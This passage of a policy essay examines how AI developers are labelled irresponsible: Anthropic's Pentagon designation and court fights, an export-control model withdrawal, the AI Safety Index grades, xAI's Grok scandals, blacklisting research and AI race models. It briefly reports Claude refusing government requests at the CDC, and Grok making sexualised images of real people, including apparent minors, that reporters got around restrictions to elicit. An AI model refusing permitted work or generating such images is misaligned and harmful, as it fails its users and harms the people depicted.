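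Her warning matters for AI safety because the restrictions the majority describes include Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. If the reason for a restriction is irrelevant, this safeguard could also count as a risk. The Secretary would still have to show that excluding the supplier was necessary, but the majority deferred heavily to him on national security. In principle, a developer could lose Pentagon contracts for following its own safety framework, even though it could be liable in California if it didn't.

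The different wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict between the courts. One law refers to "any person" and the other to "an adversary", and the first term fits Anthropic more easily. Lin also ruled on a broader set of actions, including the president's order and the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic. But these differences in wording don't explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation, and that prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough.

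Evidence supports both accounts of the motive. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term, and presumably would not have carried it out if Amodei had accepted the term. But Michael also wrote in his memo that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" raised the risk. The refusal probably caused the exclusion, and the criticism seems to have made the government's response harsher.

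The courts also drew different conclusions from some of the same incidents. Lin describes one case in which Claude refused government requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The dispute over a military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The majority saw such incidents as reasons for uncertainty, but Anthropic did not insist on stopping the government in either of these two.

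### The government's case

The government's best argument is that soldiers need to know a tool will work, and Anthropic decides during training what Claude should refuse. This argument does not depend on sabotage. Nobody can reliably determine these tendencies by inspecting the finished model, and tests may miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances. The Pentagon would have to rely on Anthropic's choices again with each new version. Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the two restrictions. An officer might not have time to make that call during an attack.

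Buying a different model would solve only part of this problem, because a contractor could still build Claude into a system the Pentagon buys. An exclusion that covers contractors' defence work prevents this.

Another argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president and Congress can prohibit a use of AI, but the public cannot remove Anthropic's managers. The appeals court majority said that the president and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Joel Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The Justice Department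 argued at the July hearing before Lin, which the journalist Roger Parloff followed for Lawfare, that the government had simply acted as a party to a contract.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to use Claude in weapons, and reasonable ones for keeping it out of contractors' defence work. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But these reasons do not justify making the Federal Housing Finance Agency give up Claude, or telling an aircraft manufacturer not to use it to write advertisements. They also do not show that Anthropic is a likely saboteur, which is what most people would take "supply chain risk" to mean.

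The democratic argument is also stronger when applied to the restriction on surveillance than to the one on autonomous weapons. An AI company has no special authority to decide whether the law protects Americans well enough from surveillance. That is a political question, though Congress has a better claim to settle it than the Pentagon does. Whether Claude can be trusted to choose and attack targets is largely a technical question, and Anthropic knows more than most about how its models fail.

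### What remains in force

Lin annulled the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, along with the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. The § 4713 exclusion stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it in their other business.

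Neither case is over. The government appealed against Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, which paused the case to wait for the D.C. Circuit. That appeal was still open in October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case there. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), and that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

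### The June order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The same month, OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Yet Trump's June executive order on voluntary review of new models disclaims any licensing requirement.

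An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice. A licence is permission a company must have before it acts. If officials can force a model off the market after its release, a prudent developer will ask them first and accept their conditions. The review then becomes compulsory in effect, as David Sacks had feared, although Congress never passed a law requiring it.

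The argument about incentives is convincing, but one forced withdrawal and one request are weak evidence of a settled system. A stronger objection is that the rules are still secret, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Developers therefore cannot design models to pass the review, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competitors equally.

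Officials may have good reasons to keep some details secret. If they find that a model can break into a particular kind of power station, publishing the test could help attackers. That risk does not justify hiding which abilities lead to a review, who decides or how long it may take. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, so a government could publish its thresholds too.

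Courts also offer little protection against such a short order. The models were unavailable for 19 days. Lin's first ruling against the Pentagon was unusually fast, and it still came 17 days after Anthropic sued.

### Comparing the possible judges

Government agencies, courts, developers, campaign groups and international bodies could all judge whether a developer is irresponsible. Each has a different weakness.

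| Judge | Expertise | Independence | Chance to answer | Removing the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Can test models and use secret intelligence | Answers to politicians and may be a customer | Depends on the statute | Usually requires asking the same agency |
| Court | Relies on evidence from the parties | Does not depend on either party | A hearing, with appeals | Can annul a designation, but often takes months |
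| Developer | Knows its own models best | Has a commercial interest | Only if it chooses, or a contract requires it | Its own decision |
| Campaign group | Varies, and often relies on public information | Free of the government, but supporters may have interests | Not required | A correction or a better grade |
| International body | Would have to hire experts or borrow them from members | Not tied to one government, but members have interests | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty |

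Which agency judges a developer makes a large difference. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, negotiated with it, accused it and decided the case. It then reviewed its own decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). CAISI, the government's testing body, would have been better placed to look for hidden functions in Claude. It has never been Anthropic's military customer, although it belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the June withdrawal.

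Courts are the most independent of the five, but they were judging the Pentagon's conduct rather than Anthropic's. They had to decide whether Hegseth had acted lawfully and had enough evidence, and neither court ruled on whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons. A court can clear a company of a designation without finding that the company is responsible. Anthropic also needed the money and lawyers to run two cases at once, which a small developer might not have.

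A developer's expertise makes its evidence about its own models valuable, but it is poorly placed to judge its competitors. Anthropic can close the account of a customer it suspects of distillation, and the customer cannot appeal to an independent tribunal. Anthropic needed no authority over the Pentagon to refuse to lift its two restrictions, because it was deciding what it would sell, and the Pentagon did not have to accept that decision.

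Campaign groups can rely on informal procedures because nobody has to obey their judgments. A government that used the MisAnthropic signatories' verdict as grounds for a ban would need much stronger evidence than the signatories gave, and would have to hear Anthropic's response.

No international body can currently designate a developer as rogue. MIRI's draft treaty would let an accused state answer a complaint, but a company would have to rely on its own government to defend it. That government might protect the company as a national champion, or it might be the accuser, as the Pentagon was in March.

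Dividing the work would therefore be safer than trusting any one of these judges. Evaluators with access to the models could establish the facts. An agency with no contract at stake could then apply published criteria and hear the company's response, and a court could review the decision. California's SB 53 already separates two of these roles, because the Attorney General has to persuade a court before a company pays a penalty. The Pentagon, by contrast, could exclude Anthropic first and leave it to sue.

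In a real emergency, an agency would have to act before holding a hearing. Congress could allow this but make the orders expire after, for example, 30 days unless the agency gave the company its evidence and defended the order in court. Under that rule, the Commerce Department could still have acted on 12 June. Hegseth could still have excluded Anthropic in March, but he would have had to justify the exclusion by early April to keep it in force.

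## Does public criticism change what developers and states do?

Even a fair judgement is of little use if developers can ignore it. Unlike a designation, which has legal force, an informal label works only if people who can reward or punish the developer act on it, or if the developer's managers want to be thought responsible. These routes would leave different evidence.

| Route | Evidence it would leave | What else could explain that evidence |
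|---|---|---|
| Customers buy elsewhere | Cancelled contracts, with buyers giving the label as their reason | A competitor's model is better or cheaper |
| Investors stay away or pay less | A share price that falls further than competitors' when the label appears | Bad financial news on the same day |
| Employees leave or turn down jobs | Resignation letters, unfilled posts, higher pay | Exhaustion, or a better offer |
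| Regulators step in | Investigations, bans or laws that cite the criticism | Officials were reacting to the harm itself |
| Managers have their pride | A change that nobody paid for or required | The company had already planned it |

A change that follows criticism is weak evidence that the criticism caused it, because critics tend to speak up when a company is already in trouble and likely to change something anyway. A better test is whether the criticised company changes when similar companies that were not criticised do not.

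### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The most regular public label for AI developers is a report card. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale dangers from technology, has published four editions since 2024. For the latest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. They sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains:

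- **Risk assessment:** tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders
- **Current harms:** benchmark scores, serious incidents, privacy and military use
- **Safety frameworks:** how well the published framework identifies, measures and controls risks
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people
- **Governance and accountability:** legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
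- **Information sharing:** openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges, and lobbying

Seven outside experts then gave the grades, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each graded only the domains they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The Winter 2025 scores below come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

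| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 | No |
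| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | – | No |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The rankings exaggerate Meta's progress. Only 0.07 points had separated fourth place from sixth in the winter. Meta would have come fourth in the summer even with its old score, because the two companies that had been just above it scored lower. Seven of the eight companies in both editions lost points, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39.

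Some of the variation in scores is probably noise. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in July 2025, 1.02 that December and 0.47 the following July, and its safety practices are unlikely to have improved and then worsened so much within a year. Between the last two editions, two reviewers left and one joined, and the Institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a change in score came from changes to the panel.

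### Silent companies and a campaigning publisher

Four of the nine companies did not answer the 2026 survey, and three of those four failed. Not answering directly lowers a company's score, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, going from an F to an A on this one would add about 0.07 to the overall score, just enough to have moved xAI from an F to a D−.

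Silence also lowers grades indirectly. Meta and Google DeepMind used the survey to describe whistleblowing arrangements they had not fully published, which reviewers could then credit. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish bad practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. When some companies disclosed very little, a few reviewers found almost nothing to grade, while other reviewers gave the companies credit for the absence of reported retaliation. An F for a silent company therefore mostly means that outsiders have little reason to trust it. But answering does not guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai returned the survey and still got an F for governance.

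The Institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Endorsement of that statement is another of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a developer can gain marks by joining the Institute's campaign. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer criticised Anthropic in October.

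These interests affect the level of the grades more than the companies' ranking. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the score, and no company got better than a D+ for it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off could reasonably ignore that domain, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still lead without it. The panel also failed one company each from the United States, China and Europe, which would be strange if the Institute were targeting one country.

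The companies seem to have followed the easier advice. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute told Meta to answer the survey and improve its risk assessments, and by the summer Meta had answered and reported more tests. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, as it had promised. The Institute had also told Anthropic and OpenAI to replace vague thresholds with measurable ones, and it had to repeat that advice in July. Between the December and July editions, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. It kept first place with a score 0.01 lower, so a company that cared only about its rank would have learned that it could drop such a commitment without losing its place.

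### What xAI changed, and when

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. The next day xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without publishing results from safety tests. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and said that other leading developers documented their tests.

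On 20 August 2025, xAI published a safety report on Grok 4 and a finished version of its safety framework. No customer is known to have demanded either, so the timing suggests that embarrassment played a part. However, xAI had already promised a framework in Seoul, published a draft in February, and missed its own May deadline for finishing it. European rules for general-purpose models had also taken effect on 2 August. The criticism may only have sped up something xAI would have had to do anyway.

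A second scandal began in late December 2025, when users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Governments and the company then reacted to each other within days:

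- **9 January 2026:** X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. The British government called this insulting to victims.
- **10–11 January:** Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok.
- **12 January:** Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X.
- **14 January:** California's attorney general announced an investigation. Later that day X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.
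- **26 January:** The European Commission opened its own investigation.

Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X described its new safeguards to them. The restrictions were far from complete. In January, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. It produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round.

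In this case, there is clear evidence that pressure from regulators worked. The company first kept the feature for people who paid, and restricted it more broadly only after two governments had cut off access and others had opened investigations. It is less clear what criticism would have achieved without them. Some of xAI's customers were not deterred. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its networks. Investors were not deterred either. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though most of its investors were presumably more interested in its rockets and satellites.

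xAI's score in the AI Safety Index fell mainly because its grade for governance dropped from a D to an F and its grade for information sharing from a C to a D. The scandal explains little of the fall, because reviewers had already given the company an F, the lowest grade, for current harms in the winter. The reviewers found no evidence of a substantial safety team, and no procedure that connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release. The documents xAI published after the criticism of July 2025 had apparently not changed how it decided to release models.

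Meta was graded by the same Index and faced many of the same laws, but it improved. Its grades rose in four of the six domains, although its grade for current harms fell and reviewers criticised its record on children's safety. They also noticed a change of attitude towards the risks of advanced AI after Meta reorganised its leadership. The Index had graded both companies poorly, and approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe gave both a reason to publish more, so neither the Index nor the law alone can explain why only Meta did better. A bad grade may be useful to managers who already want to change, but others can stop answering the survey.

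### Anthropic's business after two labels

Anthropic's commercial record is the most detailed available for a labelled developer. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Amodei (2026) assured customers on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected.

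Four days later Anthropic's executives described the damage to the court in much stronger terms. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their main examples:

- A partner replaced Claude with another company's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic expected sales of more than $100 million.
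- Negotiations with financial institutions, together worth about $180 million, ran into difficulty.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, giving the dispute as its reason.
- More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it.

Anthropic's finance chief said the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Amodei had reason to play down the harm because he wanted to keep customers, while the executives had to convince a judge that it was serious. The individual contracts are still good evidence that a label can lead customers to spend less, since at least one buyer gave it as the reason.

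Anthropic's revenue nevertheless rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). By late May, investors valued the company at $965 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*). Its revenue from July to September was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the previous quarter, but the filing points to other pressures, including about $600 million lost to price cuts and discounts.

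This growth does not prove that the designation was harmless. The contracts in the court filings total about $300 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. Even a loss of $3 billion would be hard to see when quarterly revenue had more than tripled since the start of the year. Nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without the dispute. The designation was also only partly in force for most of this time, because a judge suspended some of the government's actions in March. It may also have attracted some customers. TechCrunch reported that Claude's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart just after Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms.

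Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that such warnings are routine, particularly from government contractors.

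The MisAnthropic Statement appeared on 18 November, and Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a first share sale. They opened at $111.50, CBS News reported, and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*). American share indexes were at seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so a rising market cannot explain the gain.

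The sale was clearly not a disaster, but it cannot measure the Statement's effect. Economists usually estimate the effect of news on a company by calculating an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement that day

Calculating the expected return requires knowing how the share normally moves with the market, but Anthropic's shares had never traded before. A first-day rise also depends on how cautiously the banks set the offer price. Investors had known about most of the complaints in the Statement for years and may already have taken them into account. A later event, such as a decision on whether to rehear the Pentagon case, would be a better test.

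Employees also provide some evidence. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune (2026). Several researchers have left AI companies with similar warnings in recent years. But showing that criticism works through employees would require figures on how many people turned down jobs or demanded more money, and companies do not publish those.

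Anthropic has had less than three weeks to change anything in response to the Statement. But it was able to defy the Pentagon, so it can probably defy a petition too.

### Blacklists and shaming in other fields

Researchers have studied labels for much longer in finance and human rights, where they can compare many countries over many years. The most successful example may be the public lists of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but it publishes the names of countries whose laws fall short, agrees on a reform plan with most of them, and removes a country once inspectors have confirmed the reforms.

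The political scientist Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, studied what happened after the FATF began its present system of lists in 2010. She compared how soon listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF requires, and found that listing sped this up. Her explanation is that banks read the list:

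1. The FATF names a country.
2. Foreign banks treat its customers as riskier and check their payments more closely, or stop dealing with them.
3. Local banks and businesses lose money and press their government to act.
4. The government changes the law to get off the list.

Thailand fits this pattern. The FATF moved it to a more serious list in February 2012. Thailand passed a new law on terrorist financing early in 2013. The FATF moved it back to a milder list that February and stopped monitoring it in June.

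*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that being on the FATF's gray list, the milder of its lists, reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. It used data on 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017. But *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general fall in cross-border banking after listing. Some of the improvement in listed countries' laws may also come from the FATF's detailed reform plans rather than the shame of being listed.

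Shaming governments over human rights has a more mixed record. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton compared publicity about abuses in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 with what their governments did afterwards. The publicity came from Amnesty International, Western news magazines and the United Nations. Governments often improved political rights, for instance by holding elections, but they rarely reduced killings, torture and political imprisonment, and sometimes increased them. Some could not control their own police or soldiers. Others seem to have made a visible improvement, such as allowing an election, while using violence to limit its effects, for example by terrorising the opposition.

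Critics concentrate on the worst offenders, so continued abuse after criticism does not prove that the criticism caused it. Hafner-Burton's results are still a reason to check whether a government or company has changed the conduct that prompted the complaint or something easier. AI developers have mostly changed the easier things. They publish more about their tests and whistleblowing policies than they did in 2024, but four of the leading American developers have weakened their promises to stop.

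How a government responds to criticism depends partly on who makes it. In *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states comment on one another's human rights records. States were gentler with their friends, but the government under review accepted a critical recommendation from a friend more often than a very similar one from another state. In her book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman argues that governments are therefore most eager to shame the rivals who are least likely to listen. Criticism from a rival looks like an attack on the nation, so leaders can gain support at home by defying it and look weak if they give in.

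In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2019), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones reports that Chinese state media were more willing to publicise foreign criticism when it came from a geopolitical opponent. In a survey experiment, Chinese respondents who read American criticism of women's rights in China became less critical of their country's record. A Chinese government that wants to resist American rules on AI may therefore want to publicise American officials' criticism of its companies.

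### Which AI labels meet the conditions for success

Together, these studies suggest that a label is most likely to work when whoever applies it is credible and not a rival, the target depends on people who control money or access, those people act on the label, and the target knows how to clear its name. It also helps if the target cannot satisfy its critics by making an easier change instead. In AI, labels usually meet only some of these conditions.

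The September advisory on distillation meets very few of the conditions for effective public criticism. A rival government published it, gave readers little evidence they could check, and did not explain how a company could get its name removed. Terman's theory predicts defiance, and China's Commerce Ministry did threaten countermeasures. Another government, perhaps one that buys from both American and Chinese developers, would have a better chance of getting an answer if it raised the same facts.

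The Pentagon's designation cost Anthropic contracts because it had consequences for customers. But the Pentagon was a party to the dispute, and a court found that it had acted in retaliation. To get off the list, Anthropic would have had to accept the contract term it had already refused on principle. The MisAnthropic Statement has no legal consequences, and its signatories disagree about what Anthropic should do, so the company could not satisfy all of them.

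The AI Safety Index is closer to the FATF's lists. It appears regularly, uses published indicators and includes advice for each company on how to improve. But no large customer, lender or insurer is known to set its terms by the grades, as banks do with the FATF's lists. The FATF's method also works best on countries that need foreign money more than foreign banks need them. The leading AI developers are in the opposite position, with investors competing to buy their shares.

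The measures against Grok met more of the conditions than any of these. Several governments that were not xAI's competitors objected to a specific feature on grounds that most people accept. Two of them cut off access until the company responded, and xAI changed the feature within days, though not thoroughly. The same approach would be harder to use against a company for training a dangerous model, because the public could not see the offence and governments would not agree on the rule.

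Insurers might eventually supply some of the missing pressure by refusing to cover developers with failing grades or charging them more. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. If developers cannot buy that cover, insurers' judgments of their safety will put little financial pressure on them.

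## Does exclusion slow dangerous development or speed up the race?

A government that cannot shame a developer into changing can still deny it chips, customers or partners. This might deter carelessness, or slow a careless developer too much for it to build anything dangerous. But it could backfire if a developer that falls behind cuts corners to catch up, or if the rivalry becomes so bitter that the leaders cut corners too. Simple models of AI races help to show when each effect should be larger.

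### Capability, safety and hostility

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities matter for each team:

- **Capability, c**, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety, s**, which the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Hostility, e**, from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster).

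In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level (c − s) wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. They looked for the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

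s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1, two completely hostile teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of such races would end in disaster. With five completely hostile teams, 80% would. Halving the hostility reduces the risk of disaster from 80% to 60% for five teams and from 50% to zero for two.

Removing a competitor therefore helps only if it does not make the remaining ones much more hostile. If a quarrel over expelling one of five teams raised hostility among the other four from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk of disaster would rise from 60% to 67%.

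Export controls usually slow a competitor rather than remove it from the race. The version of the model in which teams know each other's capabilities fits this case better. In that version, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of hostility between teams. With a lead of 0.4 and hostility of 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. If controls widen the lead to 0.6, safety rises to 0.75, but if they also raise hostility to 1, safety rises only to 0.6. This supports the third view's claim that a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, though added hostility can cancel much of the benefit.

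These models assume that the winner takes nearly everything. The research review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises the models for leaving out the social setting in which companies work, and disputes the winner-takes-all assumption because several advanced AI systems may coexist. Claude, GPT and Gemini already share a market, and a company that can prosper in second place has less reason to take risks to come first. The assumption fits superintelligence better, if the first developer to build it could dominate the others.

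### Penalties, rewards and pledges

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied what competitors could do about a careless developer. In their model, two developers choose in each round whether to take precautions. A careful developer gives up some of its payoff and advances one step, while a careless one gives up nothing and advances v steps, where v is greater than 1. The winner gets a large prize, but a careless winner loses everything with probability p. Over time, developers copy whichever approach has had the highest payoff.

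| Chance of disaster, p | If v = 1.5 | Result without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/v | Below 33% | Carelessness spreads, and developers as a group gain from it |
| From 1 − 1/v to 1 − 1/(3v) | 33% to 78% | Carelessness spreads, although all would gain if everyone were careful |
| Above 1 − 1/(3v) | Above 78% | Careful developers win out |

The lower boundary comes from comparing two careless developers with two careful ones. The careless pair finish v times as fast but keep the prize with probability only 1 − p, so they do better when v(1 − p) > 1.

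Careful developers can penalise a careless one by slowing it down, though doing so also slows their own work. Han and colleagues give the examples of reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, and refusing to collaborate. When the risk is between the two boundaries, such penalties reduce carelessness even if they slow the punisher as much as the target. When the risk is lower, penalties that slow the target a lot and the punisher only a little lead to over-regulation, because they suppress risk-taking that would have left developers better off.

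Careful developers can also reward one another, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Rewards do not over-regulate in this model, but they usually reduce carelessness less than penalties do. They do better only when the helper gives up a lot and the recipient gains much more than that. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while the risk is unknown, and penalties for "rogue or unsafe developers" once the risk is clearly high.

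Their definition of over-regulation would be a poor guide for frontier AI, because it counts only the developers' winnings. In the model, a careless developer loses its prize if there is a disaster, but nobody else is harmed. With v = 1.5, carelessness counts as worthwhile even at a 30% chance of disaster, which would be absurd if the disaster were an engineered pandemic. Including the harm to everyone else would justify penalties at much lower risks.

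If nobody can measure the risk, it is hard to penalise developers only when the risk is high. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to make a binding promise to be careful. If two competitors both promise and one cheats, the other or an outside body can punish it. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without penalty.

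In this model, when the risk is low, most developers take risks openly and refuse to promise to be careful. At moderate risk, the most successful developers make the promise, keep it with anyone who also makes it, and punish those who break it. They are careless when a competitor refuses to promise, so that the competitor cannot take advantage of their caution. If punishment sets the punisher back too much for the effect it has, some developers promise and then cheat.

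This is a reason to treat a broken promise more severely than a refusal to sign. Meta openly refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so everyone could plan accordingly. The Seoul commitments had no penalty for companies that signed and then published nothing. The model is also a partial defense of companies whose safety frameworks let them relax their safeguards if a competitor is careless. But the developers in the model learn by watching many races and copying the winners, which would be impossible if one careless project killed everyone.

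### How large a penalty would have to be

An invented example shows how the accuracy of a penalty matters as well as its size. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each wins half the time and expects 50. A careless lab wins 80% of the time against a careful one, but has a 10% chance of an accident that destroys the prize, so it expects:

0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72

Carelessness therefore gains it 22. Now suppose that a regulator penalises careless labs with probability q and, by mistake, careful labs with probability r. A penalty F deters carelessness only if:

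72 − qF ≤ 50 − rF, which means that (q − r)F ≥ 22

| Chance of penalising a careless lab, q | Chance of penalising a careful lab, r | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | About 73 |
| 30% | 10% | 110 |
| 60% | 10% | 44 |
| 30% | 30% | None |

Penalising one careful lab in ten raises the necessary penalty by half, to more than the prize itself. Catching careless labs twice as often then reduces it to 44, so a regulator might do better to pay for more inspectors than to ask for larger fines. If the regulator is as likely to penalise a careful lab as a careless one, no penalty can deter carelessness. If it is more likely to penalise the careful lab, a larger penalty makes carelessness more attractive.

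The lab gains more from carelessness if its competitor is careless and beyond the regulator's reach. If the lab stayed careful, it would win only 20% of the time, for an expected payoff of 20. If it became careless too, the two would be evenly matched and its expected payoff would be 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. Carelessness would therefore gain it 25, so with q = 30% and no mistakes, the penalty needed to deter it would be about 83. A penalty of 75 would keep both labs careful if the same regulator covered them, but it would not deter a lab facing a careless foreign competitor. This is a good argument for restraining that competitor or persuading it to accept the same rule.

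A ban based on a company's nationality is an extreme case of q = r. Suppose losing access to chips cuts a lab's chance of winning by a quarter, whether or not it is careful. The lab would then expect 37.5 if careful and 54 if careless, so it would still have a reason to be careless. The ban could reduce the danger by making the lab less likely to win, but it would not make the lab more careful.

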